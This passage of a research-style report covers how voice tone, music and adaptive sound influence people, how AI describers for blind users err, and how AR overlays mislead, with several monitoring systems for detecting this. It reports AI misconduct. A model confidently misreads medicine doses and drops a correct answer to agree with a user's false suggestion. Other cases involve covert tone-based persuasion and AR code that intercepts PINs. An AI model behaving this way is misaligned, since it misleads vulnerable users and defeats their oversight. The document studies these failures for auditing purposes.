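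*The Sound of Persuasion* describes phone calls in which AI agents tried to change the political views of 4,300 people. All the agents had the same instructions, and each had a male or female voice chosen at random. The voice's gender made no overall difference to how persuasive the agents were, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes.

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 automated sales calls. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekend. Some of these differences may be due to chance, as usually happens when many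 subgroups are compared. Even so, an auditor who tests one voice on one group of listeners should be wary of declaring it harmless for everyone.

Much of the strongest evidence on tone comes from recordings of people, and synthetic voices may not have the same effect. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), 40 Chinese listeners rated AI-cloned voices as less human and less emotionally rich than real ones. This difference seems to be disappearing. eCommerceNews reports a benchmark in which 300 listeners compared AI speech with the original human recordings. The best system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Voice, scored 1101 and the humans scored 1045. On the usual scale for such rankings, listeners would prefer the AI speech about 58% of the time.

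### Music in shops

Background sound has no words to transcribe, so a transcript might at most note "music playing". Most of the well-known evidence about its influence on choices comes from shops and long predates generative AI.

Ronald Milliman's 1982 study is a standard reference on music tempo and shopping. Gambero Rosso's *Classical Music encourages us to choose more expensive wines* reports that faster music made customers walk faster, and that slower customers spent about 38% more than faster ones. Stated this way, the figure does not isolate the effect of the music, because people with long shopping lists also tend to linger.

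In the better-known experiment, North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999) played French and German music on alternate days for two weeks beside a supermarket display of French and German wines (*The influence of in-store music on wine selections*). French wine sold better on the French days and German wine on the German days. Phill Agnew, a marketing podcaster who interviewed North, says French wine made up 83% of sales with French music and German wine made up 65% with German music. If those figures are right, French wine's share was 35% with German music and 83% with French music.

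The New York Times (1997) reported that 44 customers, about half the buyers, answered a questionnaire, and only 6 of them said the type of music had influenced their choice. The customers could plainly hear an accordion, but if the effect was real, most of them missed the connection between the music and the bottle they chose.

The sample of about 90 buyers over 14 days was small for such a striking result. The number of days also matters, because everyone who shopped on a given day heard the same music. A local event or a change of staff on a few of those days could have skewed the results.

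*In-store selection of wine* (2003) tested the same idea with 435 visitors to a wine store and found no significant effect. This casts serious doubt on the original figures but doesn't settle the matter, since customers of a specialist shop may arrive knowing what they want, and not all visitors buy. North found effects again in later work with Lorraine Sheridan and Charles Areni. The Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior* describes that work as showing that music affects which products people choose and what they will pay.

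An older experiment compared classical music with chart hits in a wine shop over two months. Customers bought more expensive wine when classical music was playing, but not more wine, according to Strefa Psychologii Muzyki's *About wine with music in the background*. Overall, the evidence shows that music can sometimes influence a purchase, but it isn't strong enough to predict that a particular track will make half of a shop's customers choose a different product.

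### Sound that adapts to the listener

Software can generate a different sound for each person, whereas a shop plays the same song to everybody. The app Endel, for example, makes background sound for sleep, relaxation and concentration, and can adjust it to conditions such as the time of day, the weather and the listener's heart rate. Voice filters could adapt speech in a similar way. Guerouaou and colleagues mention work on altering a tired call-centre operator's voice to make callers less aggressive.

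To reconstruct what such a system did, an investigator would need the readings it took from the listener, the version of the software that turned them into sound, and the sound itself. Software that composes as it plays leaves no finished track to look up later. The maker could save the audio, but eight hours of sleep sounds at 64 kilobits per second take up about 230 megabytes, or 230 terabytes a night for a million listeners. The maker could instead save the sensor readings, settings and random numbers, which would take up far less space and let the software generate the same sound again.

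That copy would show what the software computed, but not how loudly the headphones played it or whether they were in the listener's ears. A fuller log also carries a privacy risk, because a record of someone's heart rate through the night is sensitive. Keeping the log on the listener's device would reduce that risk and give the listener some recourse.

Sound that adapts to the listener's body is also harder to test, because calm and anxious listeners will hear different sounds. Simply comparing those sounds would confuse their effects with differences between the listeners. One remedy is to play each person in a control group the soundtrack generated for someone else. Both groups then hear the same set of sounds, but only one group hears sound that responds to their own bodies.

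### How to run a fixed-wording test

A red team testing whether a warm voice makes people more willing to share their location with an assistant first needs two recordings with the same words. Asking a voice model to say the sentence twice is risky, since the model may change a word. It is safer to alter one recording, as the Dijon researchers did, or to have a synthesiser read a fixed text in two styles and check both results with a speech recogniser. DAVID can change pitch and brightness in a live voice, but not speed or timing, so a test of pauses needs recordings made in advance.

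A separate group of listeners should then confirm that the recordings differ in the intended way. Boidron and colleagues asked their dispatchers about several traits and found that the deeper voice made the caller seem more physically dominant, but not older or more socially dominant. This made the result easier to interpret.

The red team next assigns each participant to one voice at random and records a choice the participant makes, because opinions are a poor substitute. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI affected attitudes and actions, such as signing real petitions and donating to charity. They found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A voice might therefore change what people agree to without changing their opinions, or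 the reverse.

Afterwards, the team asks participants what they noticed, starting with an open question so that the wording doesn't give the answer away. It should then ask separately whether they noticed anything odd about the sound and whether they think it affected their choice, because the wine buyers show that one question isn't enough. The main analysis should include everyone, and a second should include only those who noticed nothing.

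The number of participants depends on the smallest shift worth finding. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people who agree with each voice, and let p̄ be their average. For equal groups, the number needed in each is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the voices have the same effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the numerator is about 3.87 and the denominator is 0.01, so each group needs about 388 people.

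| Share who agree, first and second voice | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 186 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 776 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 3,130 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,806 | 19,612 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Small shifts can still matter for a popular product, since a two-percentage-point change among a million listeners alters 20,000 decisions. A company that makes automated calls on the scale of Jia and colleagues' experiments could detect such a change in its own records, but an outside auditor who has to recruit and pay participants usually could not.

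A positive result would also need testing in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a single open conversation with an AI assistant moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations in a survey experiment with 1,406 people, but hidden persuasion over eight weeks of chatbot use had little effect. An experiment focuses people's attention on a single request, so a voice that influences them there may have much less effect amid the distractions of a normal day.

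### Consent and simulated listeners

Testing text takes much less human time than testing voice. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) used 40 Reddit posts and had language models play both the person asking for advice and the AI giving it, so the persuasive techniques in the replies could be examined without recruiting anyone to hold the conversations. A voice test with fixed wording, in which 776 people each give ten minutes, uses about 129 hours of human time and compares only two voices on one request.

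Testing these effects may also require some deception, because participants who know that the study is about a warm voice will listen for it, which could spoil the result. Aucouturier and colleagues did not tell people that the mood questionnaires and the story belonged to the same experiment. In a common compromise, participants agree in advance that the researchers will withhold some details, and later learn the full purpose and can withdraw their data. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, which an ethics board had approved, participants explicitly consented to having their individual data analyzed and received $100, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Field experiments are harder to justify, because a shopper or someone answering a sales call has usually not agreed to take part.

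A survey gives some support for distinguishing experiments from products. Guerouaou and colleagues asked 303 people, mostly young, Western and educated, to judge imaginary uses of a device that changes the emotion in a voice. Participants accepted open use. They also accepted a user hiding the device's purpose from other people, rating this 6.1 on average, where 5 was neutral. But they rated hiding the purpose from the device's own user only 3.3, even though they were told that the secrecy made the device work better. A voice assistant that covertly adjusted its tone to influence its owner would resemble the case they rejected.

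Simulated listeners would avoid both the cost and the deception. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* includes a simulated person whose beliefs change during a conversation. The program breaks each persuasive message into separate claims, updates the probabilities of a set of linked beliefs, and writes the person's next reply. This could be useful for comparing arguments, but a program that works only from the words would show no effect of tone, even where tone has a large effect on people.

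A model that accepts audio could at least respond to the difference, but its responses might not resemble a person's. Ivry and Watanabe's results also show that adding sound can make a model's judgement less reliable. One way to check whether the model responds as people do would be to give it experiments already run on people, including those in which delivery made no difference. A simulated dispatcher that sent the same vehicle to both of the Dijon fathers might be making better decisions than the physicians, but it would be a poor stand-in for them in a safety test.

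## Spoken scene descriptions for blind people

Several AI tools can describe the world aloud to a blind person. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, has a feature called Be My AI, in which a model rather than a volunteer describes a photo. ChatGPT can talk about live video from a phone, and camera glasses leave the wearer's hands free. A text log of such a service records the words, which are most of what matters, but it doesn't show whether they were correct. The listener can't compare them with the scene, and a reviewer may not have the picture.

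### From camera to spoken answer

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, on some smart glasses, a low-power chip waits for a wake word and then starts the main processor. The camera takes a picture. The glasses do some light processing but usually rely on a cloud model that is too large to run on their own chips. That model receives the picture, the user's question and the developer's instructions, and produces an answer. The user hears it through a speech synthesiser, a screen reader or the model's own voice.

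Errors can start with the picture, since a blind user can't easily tell whether a label is in the frame or hidden by a reflection. The developer's instructions can then hide the problem. *StateScribe* (2026) is a research system that tells blind people what has changed since their last visit to a place. Its prompt for live descriptions includes an instruction not to mention uncertainty, camera movement or image quality. This keeps the descriptions short and easy to listen to, but it also removes the warning signs from both the speech and the log.

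Spoken descriptions also take time to arrive. *TouchScribe* (2026) reports an average delay of 0.56 seconds between a new hand gesture and the start of simple spoken feedback about the hand. Describing a whole scene can take much longer. *MR.NAVI* (2025) reports that a navigation assistant took an average of 5.5 seconds to respond in 20 tests by its developers, with a standard deviation of 5.1 seconds. Some users reported longer waits.

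### Errors in everyday use

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o and modelled on Seeing AI, Microsoft's description service. The app described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions about it. The researchers kept the photo with every conversation, so they could check the answers against what the model had received.

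The first descriptions were good, and 91.8% of them contained no invented detail. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The table covers the 549 questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photo.

| Result | All questions (549) | Questions about text or graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, fully or in part, with nothing false | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Wholly or partly false | 22.2% | 34.6% |
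| The model declined to answer | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| No answer, or an unrelated one | 4.0% | 6.4% |

Many of the false answers were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. When text was unreadable, the model still tended to give a confident answer. It was also inconsistent about private information. It refused to tell one participant a person's gender or eye color, but read another participant's letter aloud in full, including salary details.

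Participants nevertheless rated their trust in the information at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of the 446 entries with completed surveys. Those ratings typically came from people who had checked the answer straight away, by acting on it or by asking someone sighted. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby saw the mould. Without the friend, the participant might well have given that entry a high rating. A company that relies on ratings and complaints to find errors will therefore mostly learn about the ones its users were able to catch.

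The study ran in late 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. All the participants were also experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. *ADCanvas* (2026) reports a much lower error rate in a study of blind people writing audio descriptions for videos, with false information in 4 of 68 answers to visual questions. The tasks were too different for the two rates to show how much the models had improved.

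### Live video

With live video, the user can move the camera and ask again without taking a new photo. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, 2025) watched eight blind and low-vision people use ChatGPT's live video feature to identify products, search for an umbrella and find their way around a building. The feature worked well when the relevant object was still and in view. For example, it correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa and told one participant how to tilt a label to reduce glare.

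Directions were mostly wrong or unclear. ChatGPT told one participant that there was a staircase behind them, but the camera was pointing forward and there was no staircase. In a transcript, the sentence reads like ordinary, helpful guidance, but the researchers confirmed the error by reviewing their own video of the session.

Some of the failures involved ChatGPT staying silent when it should have spoken. It told one participant it would speak up when it could see the main label on a spice bottle, but it never did as the participant turned the bottle around. Others asked for continuous descriptions and got only one answer. One participant had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times. A log of the spice bottle session would show that ChatGPT said it would speak up and then didn't, but a reviewer would need the video to know whether the label ever came into view. Someone waiting to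 hear about obstacles can also take silence to mean that the path is clear.

ChatGPT displayed a warning against using the feature for live navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it out. Someone reviewing a record of what the app displayed could therefore conclude that the company had warned its blind users, although the warning had not reached them.

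### How users check an answer

Blind people check a description by touch, smell or hearing, by photographing the object again from another angle, or by putting the same picture through several apps, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). The paper builds on this last method by showing people how descriptions from several models differ. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because two apps may run on the same model or on models that make the same mistake.

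Objects of the same shape are hard to tell apart by touch. In an older experiment with packaged food, cited by *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), blind participants caught only half of an object recogniser's errors, even after repeated attempts. Most apps also gave them few aids such as confidence ratings or alternative descriptions.

Users can also question the model. One participant in *ADCanvas* had heard that two cakes in a video were baked in a microwave, which an earlier description had not mentioned. The participant asked whether a microwave was visible at that point, and the model answered that it was not. This helped separate what the picture showed from what the model had learned or inferred elsewhere.

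The same approach backfired for one of Chang and colleagues' participants, who was holding two bottles of grapefruit-scented spray. ChatGPT named the scent correctly. When the participant asked whether it was really peppermint citrus, ChatGPT changed its answer, insisted that the label supported the new one, and apologised for having said grapefruit. Anyone reading only the transcript would wrongly conclude that the participant had caught a mistake and ChatGPT had corrected it.

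ChatGPT also told several participants to check a label or look for a sign themselves, even after some had explained that they were blind. *Sighted by Default* (2025), which began with interviews with 15 visually impaired people, treats this assumption of sight as a design problem in its own right. Touch may be a better aid to checking AI descriptions. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier work in which blind people who explored an image by touch, in layers, became more sceptical of AI errors than people who only heard a caption. None of these methods can help much when someone has two seconds to decide whether to step into a road.

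### What a reviewer can judge without the picture

A monitor could do some of the checking instead. *VIABLE* (2026) tests AI models as judges of answers to blind users, and sorts failures into 11 types. Each judge receives the images as well as the question and answer. The table groups the 11 types by whether a judge could detect them without the images. This grouping is approximate and does not come from *VIABLE*.

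| Evidence needed | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| The words are usually enough | Self-contradiction; guidance too vague to act on; irrelevant detail |
| The words are sometimes enough | Missing or misordered steps; dangerous advice |
| The picture is necessary | Wrong object or attribute; wrong position; misread text; omission of something visible; conclusion beyond the visible evidence; definite answer from an unclear image |

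A monitor needs the picture to catch six of the 11 types, including the misread doses, the false staircase and the missed mould. A monitor that reads only the text would be most useful against rambling or evasive answers, which users can already recognise.

### "The crossing is clear"

Suppose a blind pedestrian asks their glasses whether they can cross a road. The glasses take a picture, and two seconds later a voice replies, "The crossing is clear." The pedestrian steps out and a car hits them. The service has logged the sentence and deleted the picture.

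The model may have missed the car in the picture, or the car may have arrived after the camera took the picture, while the model was preparing its answer. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in two seconds, and about 76 metres in the 5.5 seconds that *MR.NAVI* took on average.

Let W stand for a wrong description and L for a correct one that came too late. An investigator who reads the log can update the odds between them with Bayes' rule:

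P(W | log) / P(L | log) = [P(log | W) / P(log | L)] × [P(W) / P(L)].

The log contains the same four words in both cases, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the investigator's odds don't change. Adding timestamps doesn't change them either, because the answer took two seconds in both cases. In the notation used earlier, T(x) records all the words but omits c, the context in which the person heard them.

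The picture would normally show whether the model missed the car or the car arrived after the picture was taken. It might also show that the pedestrian's head was turned and the car was outside the frame. Each cause needs a different fix. A model that misses cars needs better vision or should refuse the question. A slow but accurate system needs to answer faster, mention the age of the picture, or not be used for traffic decisions at all. If the company guesses the cause, it may spend months improving car recognition without fixing the delay that caused the accident.

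### How Google and Meta handle the pictures

In November 2026, *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) set out Google's protections for its Gemini-powered glasses. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that Google designed the glasses to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes a picture. The pictures do not appear in the user's Gemini History, and Google does not use them to train AI or target ads. Pogorelec describes the redaction as a design intention and advises readers to test it before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

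These are substantial protections for bystanders, but they leave the user without the most useful evidence, because even if the history keeps Gemini's answer about the crossing, it doesn't keep the picture. Leaving a picture out of the history also doesn't show whether a copy remains on a server, or for how long. When Google outlined its plans in July, eWeek's *Google's Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026) called for clearer guidance on auditability and data handling.

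Redaction also complicates an investigation. The investigator needs the redacted picture because Gemini worked from that version. They may need the original too, in case the software covered a road sign by mistake or hid something the user had asked about, such as whether a person was facing them.

Meta has let itself do much more with what its glasses capture. MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta could use a photo or video to improve its services once the wearer had used it with Meta AI or sent it for cloud processing. Meta also stored voice commands and their transcripts, and users could not turn this storage off, though they could on an older model, Ray-Ban Stories. Meta writes in its legal notice that recordings made before a user turned storage off could remain for up to a year unless the user deleted them, and that trained reviewers could examine stored recordings.

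People reviewed images as well. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors working for a company called Sama in Nairobi were watching footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses (Help Net Security, *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments*). "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one of them told the newspapers. Fortune (2026), which quoted the remark, linked the footage to users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract, saying Sama did not meet its standards, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees (The Next Web, *Meta cancelled the contract*).

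Accountability does not require Meta's practice. The contractors were labelling footage to train Meta's models, which is a different job from investigating wrong answers. A company can hold millions of pictures for training and still be unable or unwilling to find the one that an injured user needs.

### Bystanders and the people who need evidence

Someone who appears in a picture has usually not agreed to it and may not know it exists. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a German survey in which 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, pointed out that bystanders would have to learn about a recording before they could ask the wearer to delete it. In *Woman covertly filmed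 by Meta AI smart glasses*, a woman secretly filmed with Meta's glasses told CBS News, "I had no say." Fortune (2026) reported that bystanders had joined an American class action against Meta by September.

Much of this anger concerns people who film strangers on purpose. A blind person asking where the kerb is has a different aim. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) similarly distinguishes AI assistance from traditional photography, using the example of a visually impaired person looking for their keys. But the distinction weakens if the company keeps the picture, because a bystander's stored face is equally exposed whatever the wearer's purpose. European officials have not offered an exemption. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission acknowledged the benefits for people with disabilities but insisted that the glasses comply with EU law and fundamental rights. In November, as Soares reports,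 the Dutch privacy regulator recommended that people hold off buying such glasses for everyday use.

Blind users have particular reasons to want their pictures deleted. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, 16.5% of entries contained sensitive material such as medical or financial information, names or faces. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), based on 21 blind and low-vision people, argues that visual privacy for them also involves autonomy and trust. AI can replace a relative's help, as the title suggests, but someone who uses a model so that a relative won't read their mail would gain little if a contractor read it instead.

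Still, deleting the images has drawbacks, mostly for the user. After an accident, a blind user can't describe what the camera captured, and the company may be the only other party that ever had the picture. Deletion can also harm bystanders, such as a stranger whom the assistant wrongly described as holding a weapon.

Everyone can be worse off if a picture is deleted but the information software extracted from it is kept. The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a prototype that could take a photo every few seconds. Meta says it would not store the raw footage, but the extracted metadata could still be used in AI training. That metadata could include a false statement about a bystander, with no image left to disprove it.

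### Keeping less without losing the evidence

**A short rolling buffer** would keep perhaps the last 30 seconds of pictures on the glasses, continually replacing old pictures with new ones. A spoken command, or a sudden jolt picked up by the motion sensor, would save them. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since 30 seconds of video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 19 megabytes and many current glasses have 32 gigabytes. The buffer would work well for the crossing accident, as long as the device and the user's settings survived it.

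Keeping pictures only briefly would not work for a misread medicine label, because the user might discover the mistake days later. It is better to keep different pictures for different lengths of time. A close-up of a packet seldom includes a stranger, and about two-thirds of the diary entries came from living spaces. A service could offer to keep pictures of labels for a month and street scenes for 30 seconds. It would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart, and it would still have to protect pictures of prescriptions from the company's own staff.

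**Storage controlled by the user** would deal with part of that. The phone could keep an encrypted copy of each picture with the answer, which the user could give to a doctor, a lawyer or an investigator. This would restore some of the recourse that users lose when output is spoken. The company could keep only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the user later produced the picture, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that the model had received the same file. The controls would have to work with a screen reader, unlike ChatGPT's warning. The user would also need a sighted person or a second AI system to examine the picture, and could delete evidence that didn't help them.

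Bystanders have no say in either arrangement. Redacting faces in the stored copy would help, and investigators of most accidents at a crossing would need to see the car but not the faces. Research on reversible redaction might also help. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) cites work on a protocol that protects bystanders and restores their images only with consent.

**Consented test panels** are the easiest way for an outsider to test a service, and they avoid collecting strangers' images because actors who have agreed to take part can play the bystanders. Testers can print labels with known doses, park a car at a measured distance, or place an umbrella on a table, as Chang and colleagues did. They then record the scene and the spoken answer on one clock, so they can separate wrong descriptions from late ones. They should also suggest false answers to see whether the model agrees,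 and note whether it fails to speak after saying it would. None of this requires access to the company's logs.

A panel can estimate common error rates reasonably well, but it can't establish what happened to one particular pedestrian. If the 549 answers in the diary study were independent, the 22.2% rate would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Answers from the same person are related, so the true margin is wider. Rare dangers are harder to rule out. Even if 549 independent answers about traffic contained no dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 180, at 95% confidence.

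A reasonable service would therefore run panel tests, keep a short buffer of pictures for street scenes, and let users keep their own copies of label pictures. It would not use any of these pictures for training unless the user separately agreed. Some accidents would still have no picture. In those cases the log should record when the service deleted the image, so that nobody mistakes a complete transcript for proof that the description was right.

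## Misleading overlays in augmented reality

Augmented reality (AR) adds virtual content to a person's view of the real world. Some smart glasses project this content onto clear lenses, so the wearer still sees the street directly. Video see-through headsets, such as Meta's Quest 3, film the surroundings and show the wearer the video with the virtual content added. Either type can show an arrow on the pavement or a price above a shop door. Because an overlay appears on or beside a real object, a bad one can change what the wearer believes about that object.

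### Hiding an object or changing its meaning

An overlay can cover something the wearer needs to see. *ViDDAR* (Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova, 2025) gives the example of a navigation arrow that covers a real stop sign. An overlay can also leave a real object in view but change what it seems to be. If software places a realistic virtual plant on top of a smart speaker, someone may take the speaker for a flowerpot and water it.

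The researchers define both problems precisely enough for software to check. Let K be the pixels that an important real object occupies in the picture, and V the pixels that the virtual content covers. The object counts as hidden if

|K ∩ V| ≥ 0.25 |K|,

which means that the overlay covers at least a quarter of it. The researchers chose a quarter because it roughly separated hidden objects from visible ones in their own pictures. It would suit some signs badly. Most drivers would recognise a stop sign with a quarter missing, but a small patch over the number makes a speed limit sign useless.

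The second problem arises only when the virtual content lines up with the real object, looks realistic, and suggests something false about the object. A plant that floats beside the speaker or looks like a cartoon doesn't count, because the wearer will probably recognise it as virtual.

People can also follow bad advice from an overlay they know is virtual. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes a virtual arrow pointing left when the hospital's emergency room is on the right. In its other examples, an overlay changes a motorway exit number from 3 to 8 and a food label's warning from traces of nuts to traces of milk.

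Researchers usually call these cases attacks, but Xiu and Gorlatova acknowledge that well-meant content can have the same effects by accident. For example, a map program that fails to detect a stop sign can cover it with an overlay. The wearer is in the same danger either way, though an investigator would need to know which program drew the overlay and why.

heise online's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* describes a demonstration at a 2025 conference in Houston, where Xiu and Gorlatova presented a miniature city that visitors viewed through a Quest 3. It showed that an ordinary consumer headset can display misleading signs. Finding out what people do when they meet such signs takes an experiment.

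### How people react to a manipulated view

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, ran such an experiment in person with 21 people. The researchers, from the University of Washington, tested three kinds of manipulation. One targeted sight, one targeted hearing, and one targeted awareness of the surroundings. Participants did simple tasks first without manipulation and then with it, and afterwards gave interviews. Cheng (2025), in *Toward Safer Augmented Reality*, describes the tasks in more detail:

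- **Reaction.** Participants clicked in response to a real signal while coloured virtual boxes blended into their view to mislead them. The researchers counted wrong clicks, and also late ones, which they defined by comparison with the speed of 95% of clicks in the round without manipulation.
- **Attention.** Participants followed sequences of items that lit up. Most scored 5 or 6 without manipulation, but most reached only 4 with it. The manipulation here was presumably the one that targeted hearing.
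- **Focus.** Virtual cards floated in front of participants while a real monitor behind the cards displayed an instruction. The monitor became steadily harder to miss. Its background changed from blue to black, the text and window grew to their maximum size, and finally the background flashed in different colours.

The focus task shows that an overlay can cause trouble by keeping the wearer busy, even if it doesn't completely hide anything or contain a false statement. The researchers also ran the task with new instructions to pay attention to the real surroundings.

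The manipulations affected participants' performance both while they were happening and later, when the view was normal. In the interviews, participants reacted to the manipulations and interpreted them in different ways. Many had developed strategies to defend themselves, some of which backfired.

A misleading overlay can affect a driver's later decisions, which makes accidents harder to investigate. Suppose a false signal makes a driver distrust the display, and a minute later the driver ignores a correct warning. A log of only the later moment would show an accurate overlay and make the driver look careless. The investigator would also need the log of the preceding minutes, and could not count on the driver to explain the mistake.

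The study had only 21 participants, so it can't show how common such reactions are, and Cheng warns against applying its percentages to a wider population. Participants did the round without the manipulation first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop in scores.

People dislike manipulation when they notice it. Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, showed 74 people 13 videos that simulated a city walk with AR glasses. The videos contained four kinds of manipulative design, applied to places, products and people. All four made participants less comfortable, more inclined to resist and less willing to use such glasses. This dislike might discourage companies from crude manipulation, but it doesn't protect people from changes they don't notice, such as an altered exit number.

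### When several programs share the view

An AR application often contains code from other companies, such as a library that displays advertisements. In *When the User Is Inside the User Interface* (2024), Cheng, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested what one piece of code could do to another's content on five platforms: Google's ARCore, Apple's ARKit, Microsoft's HoloLens, Meta's Oculus and WebXR, which brings AR to web browsers. They placed objects from two separate pieces of code in the same scene, viewed any overlapping objects from four sides, and ran each test five times.

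| What happens to the user | Platforms that allowed it |
|---|---|
| A tap on one object sets off another, such as an advertisement | 3 of 5, unreliably on one |
| A virtual control stops responding | 5 of 5 |
| The application registers a tap the user never made | 5 of 5 |
| Other code intercepts what the user enters, such as a PIN | 5 of 5 |
| Another program's virtual content disappears | 1 of 5 (WebXR) |

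Every platform therefore allowed at least three of the five outcomes. The last outcome could remove a safety warning as easily as a rival's advertisement.

None of the platforms allowed an application to distinguish a real tap from a software-generated one. A log entry recording that the wearer tapped "I accept" is therefore weak evidence that the wearer tapped anything. On some platforms, the wearer might have tapped an object that looked completely different from the one that registered the tap.

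The researchers reported their findings to the companies, and the software versions they tested are now several years old. They accept that the threat was partly a future one, because AR devices mostly ran one immersive application at a time. AR platforms could borrow some defences from web browsers, such as marking the origin of each tap and isolating code from different companies. Others don't transfer well. A browser can ignore clicks on a button until it has been visible for a moment, but that rule would ruin an AR game with fast-moving targets. Platforms also can't simply ban invisible objects, because developers use them legitimately, such as to make virtual objects disappear behind real ones.

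### Comparing the real and augmented views

A monitor for overlays could compare the wearer's view with the same scene before the software added anything. ViDDAR, the system that Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova built, does this in five steps to find hidden objects:

1. The device sends a nearby server two pictures, one of the real scene and one with the overlay.
2. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, names the object in the real scene that most needs attention.
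3. Other software finds that object and traces its outline.
4. The server compares the two pictures pixel by pixel to find the area that the virtual content covers.
5. If the overlay covers at least a quarter of the object, the device makes the overlay more transparent.

The second step requires judgement, because a stop sign matters at a junction but not on a shelf in a sign shop. With GPT-4o as the vision-language model, ViDDAR classified 92.15% of 306 picture pairs correctly. When the researchers supplied the right object themselves, the figure rose only to 93.14%. Measuring the overlap worked considerably better than simply asking GPT-4o whether the overlay hid the object, which gave 81.04%.

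ViDDAR took 533 milliseconds on average to respond when the phone and server shared a network, and 960 milliseconds when they did not. The researchers started timing only after the model had named the important objects. The system would also need to name any new hazard that came into view before responding to it, and a cloud model typically took more than six seconds to answer.

Simple measurements of overlap cannot detect a changed meaning. To detect one, GPT-4o receives both pictures and answers questions about alignment, realism and false suggestions. It judged 82.46% of 114 pairs correctly and took 9.62 seconds. The published scores imply that it flagged 50 pairs, of which 37 were misleading, and missed 7 other misleading pairs, so about one warning in four was false. The pairs covered only ten combinations of virtual content and real setting, and performance could be quite different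 with others.

Xiu and Gorlatova later built VIM-Sense, which adds text recognition. Software first extracts any text from the real and augmented images and adds both sets of text to the prompt for GPT-4o. The model then describes the real scene and the virtual content, explains whether the virtual content interferes with information in the scene, and ends with a yes or no.

In a test on 452 pairs of videos from 202 scenes, VIM-Sense classified 402 pairs correctly (88.94%). It raised 24 false alarms among the 211 harmless pairs and missed 26 of the 241 misleading ones. The average delay was 7.07 seconds in a simulation and 7.17 seconds in 30 trials on a phone.

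The researchers' standard instructions told the model to assume that the user is hard to fool. When they told it to assume that the user is easy to fool, misses on the same pictures fell from 26 to 13, but false alarms rose from 24 to 125. The monitor has to estimate how an overlay will affect a particular person, and a sensible estimate for an experienced user may be wrong for someone wearing AR glasses for the first time.

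False alarms would also be a bigger problem in daily life than in the test, where more than half of the overlays were misleading. If 10 in every 10,000 overlays were misleading, VIM-Sense would catch about 9 of them and raise about 1,136 false alarms, assuming the same rates as in the test. Fewer than 1% of its warnings would be justified, and most wearers would soon switch it off. It might still be useful to an auditor who has time to review 1,145 flagged overlays but not all 10,000.

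The accuracy figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels. Twenty-six people checked those labels and largely agreed, but they watched the videos on ordinary screens after learning about the manipulations. Xiu and Gorlatova plan to test people who see only the augmented view and don't know anything is wrong with it. Until someone does that, it is unclear how many of the 241 misleading overlays would actually mislead a wearer.

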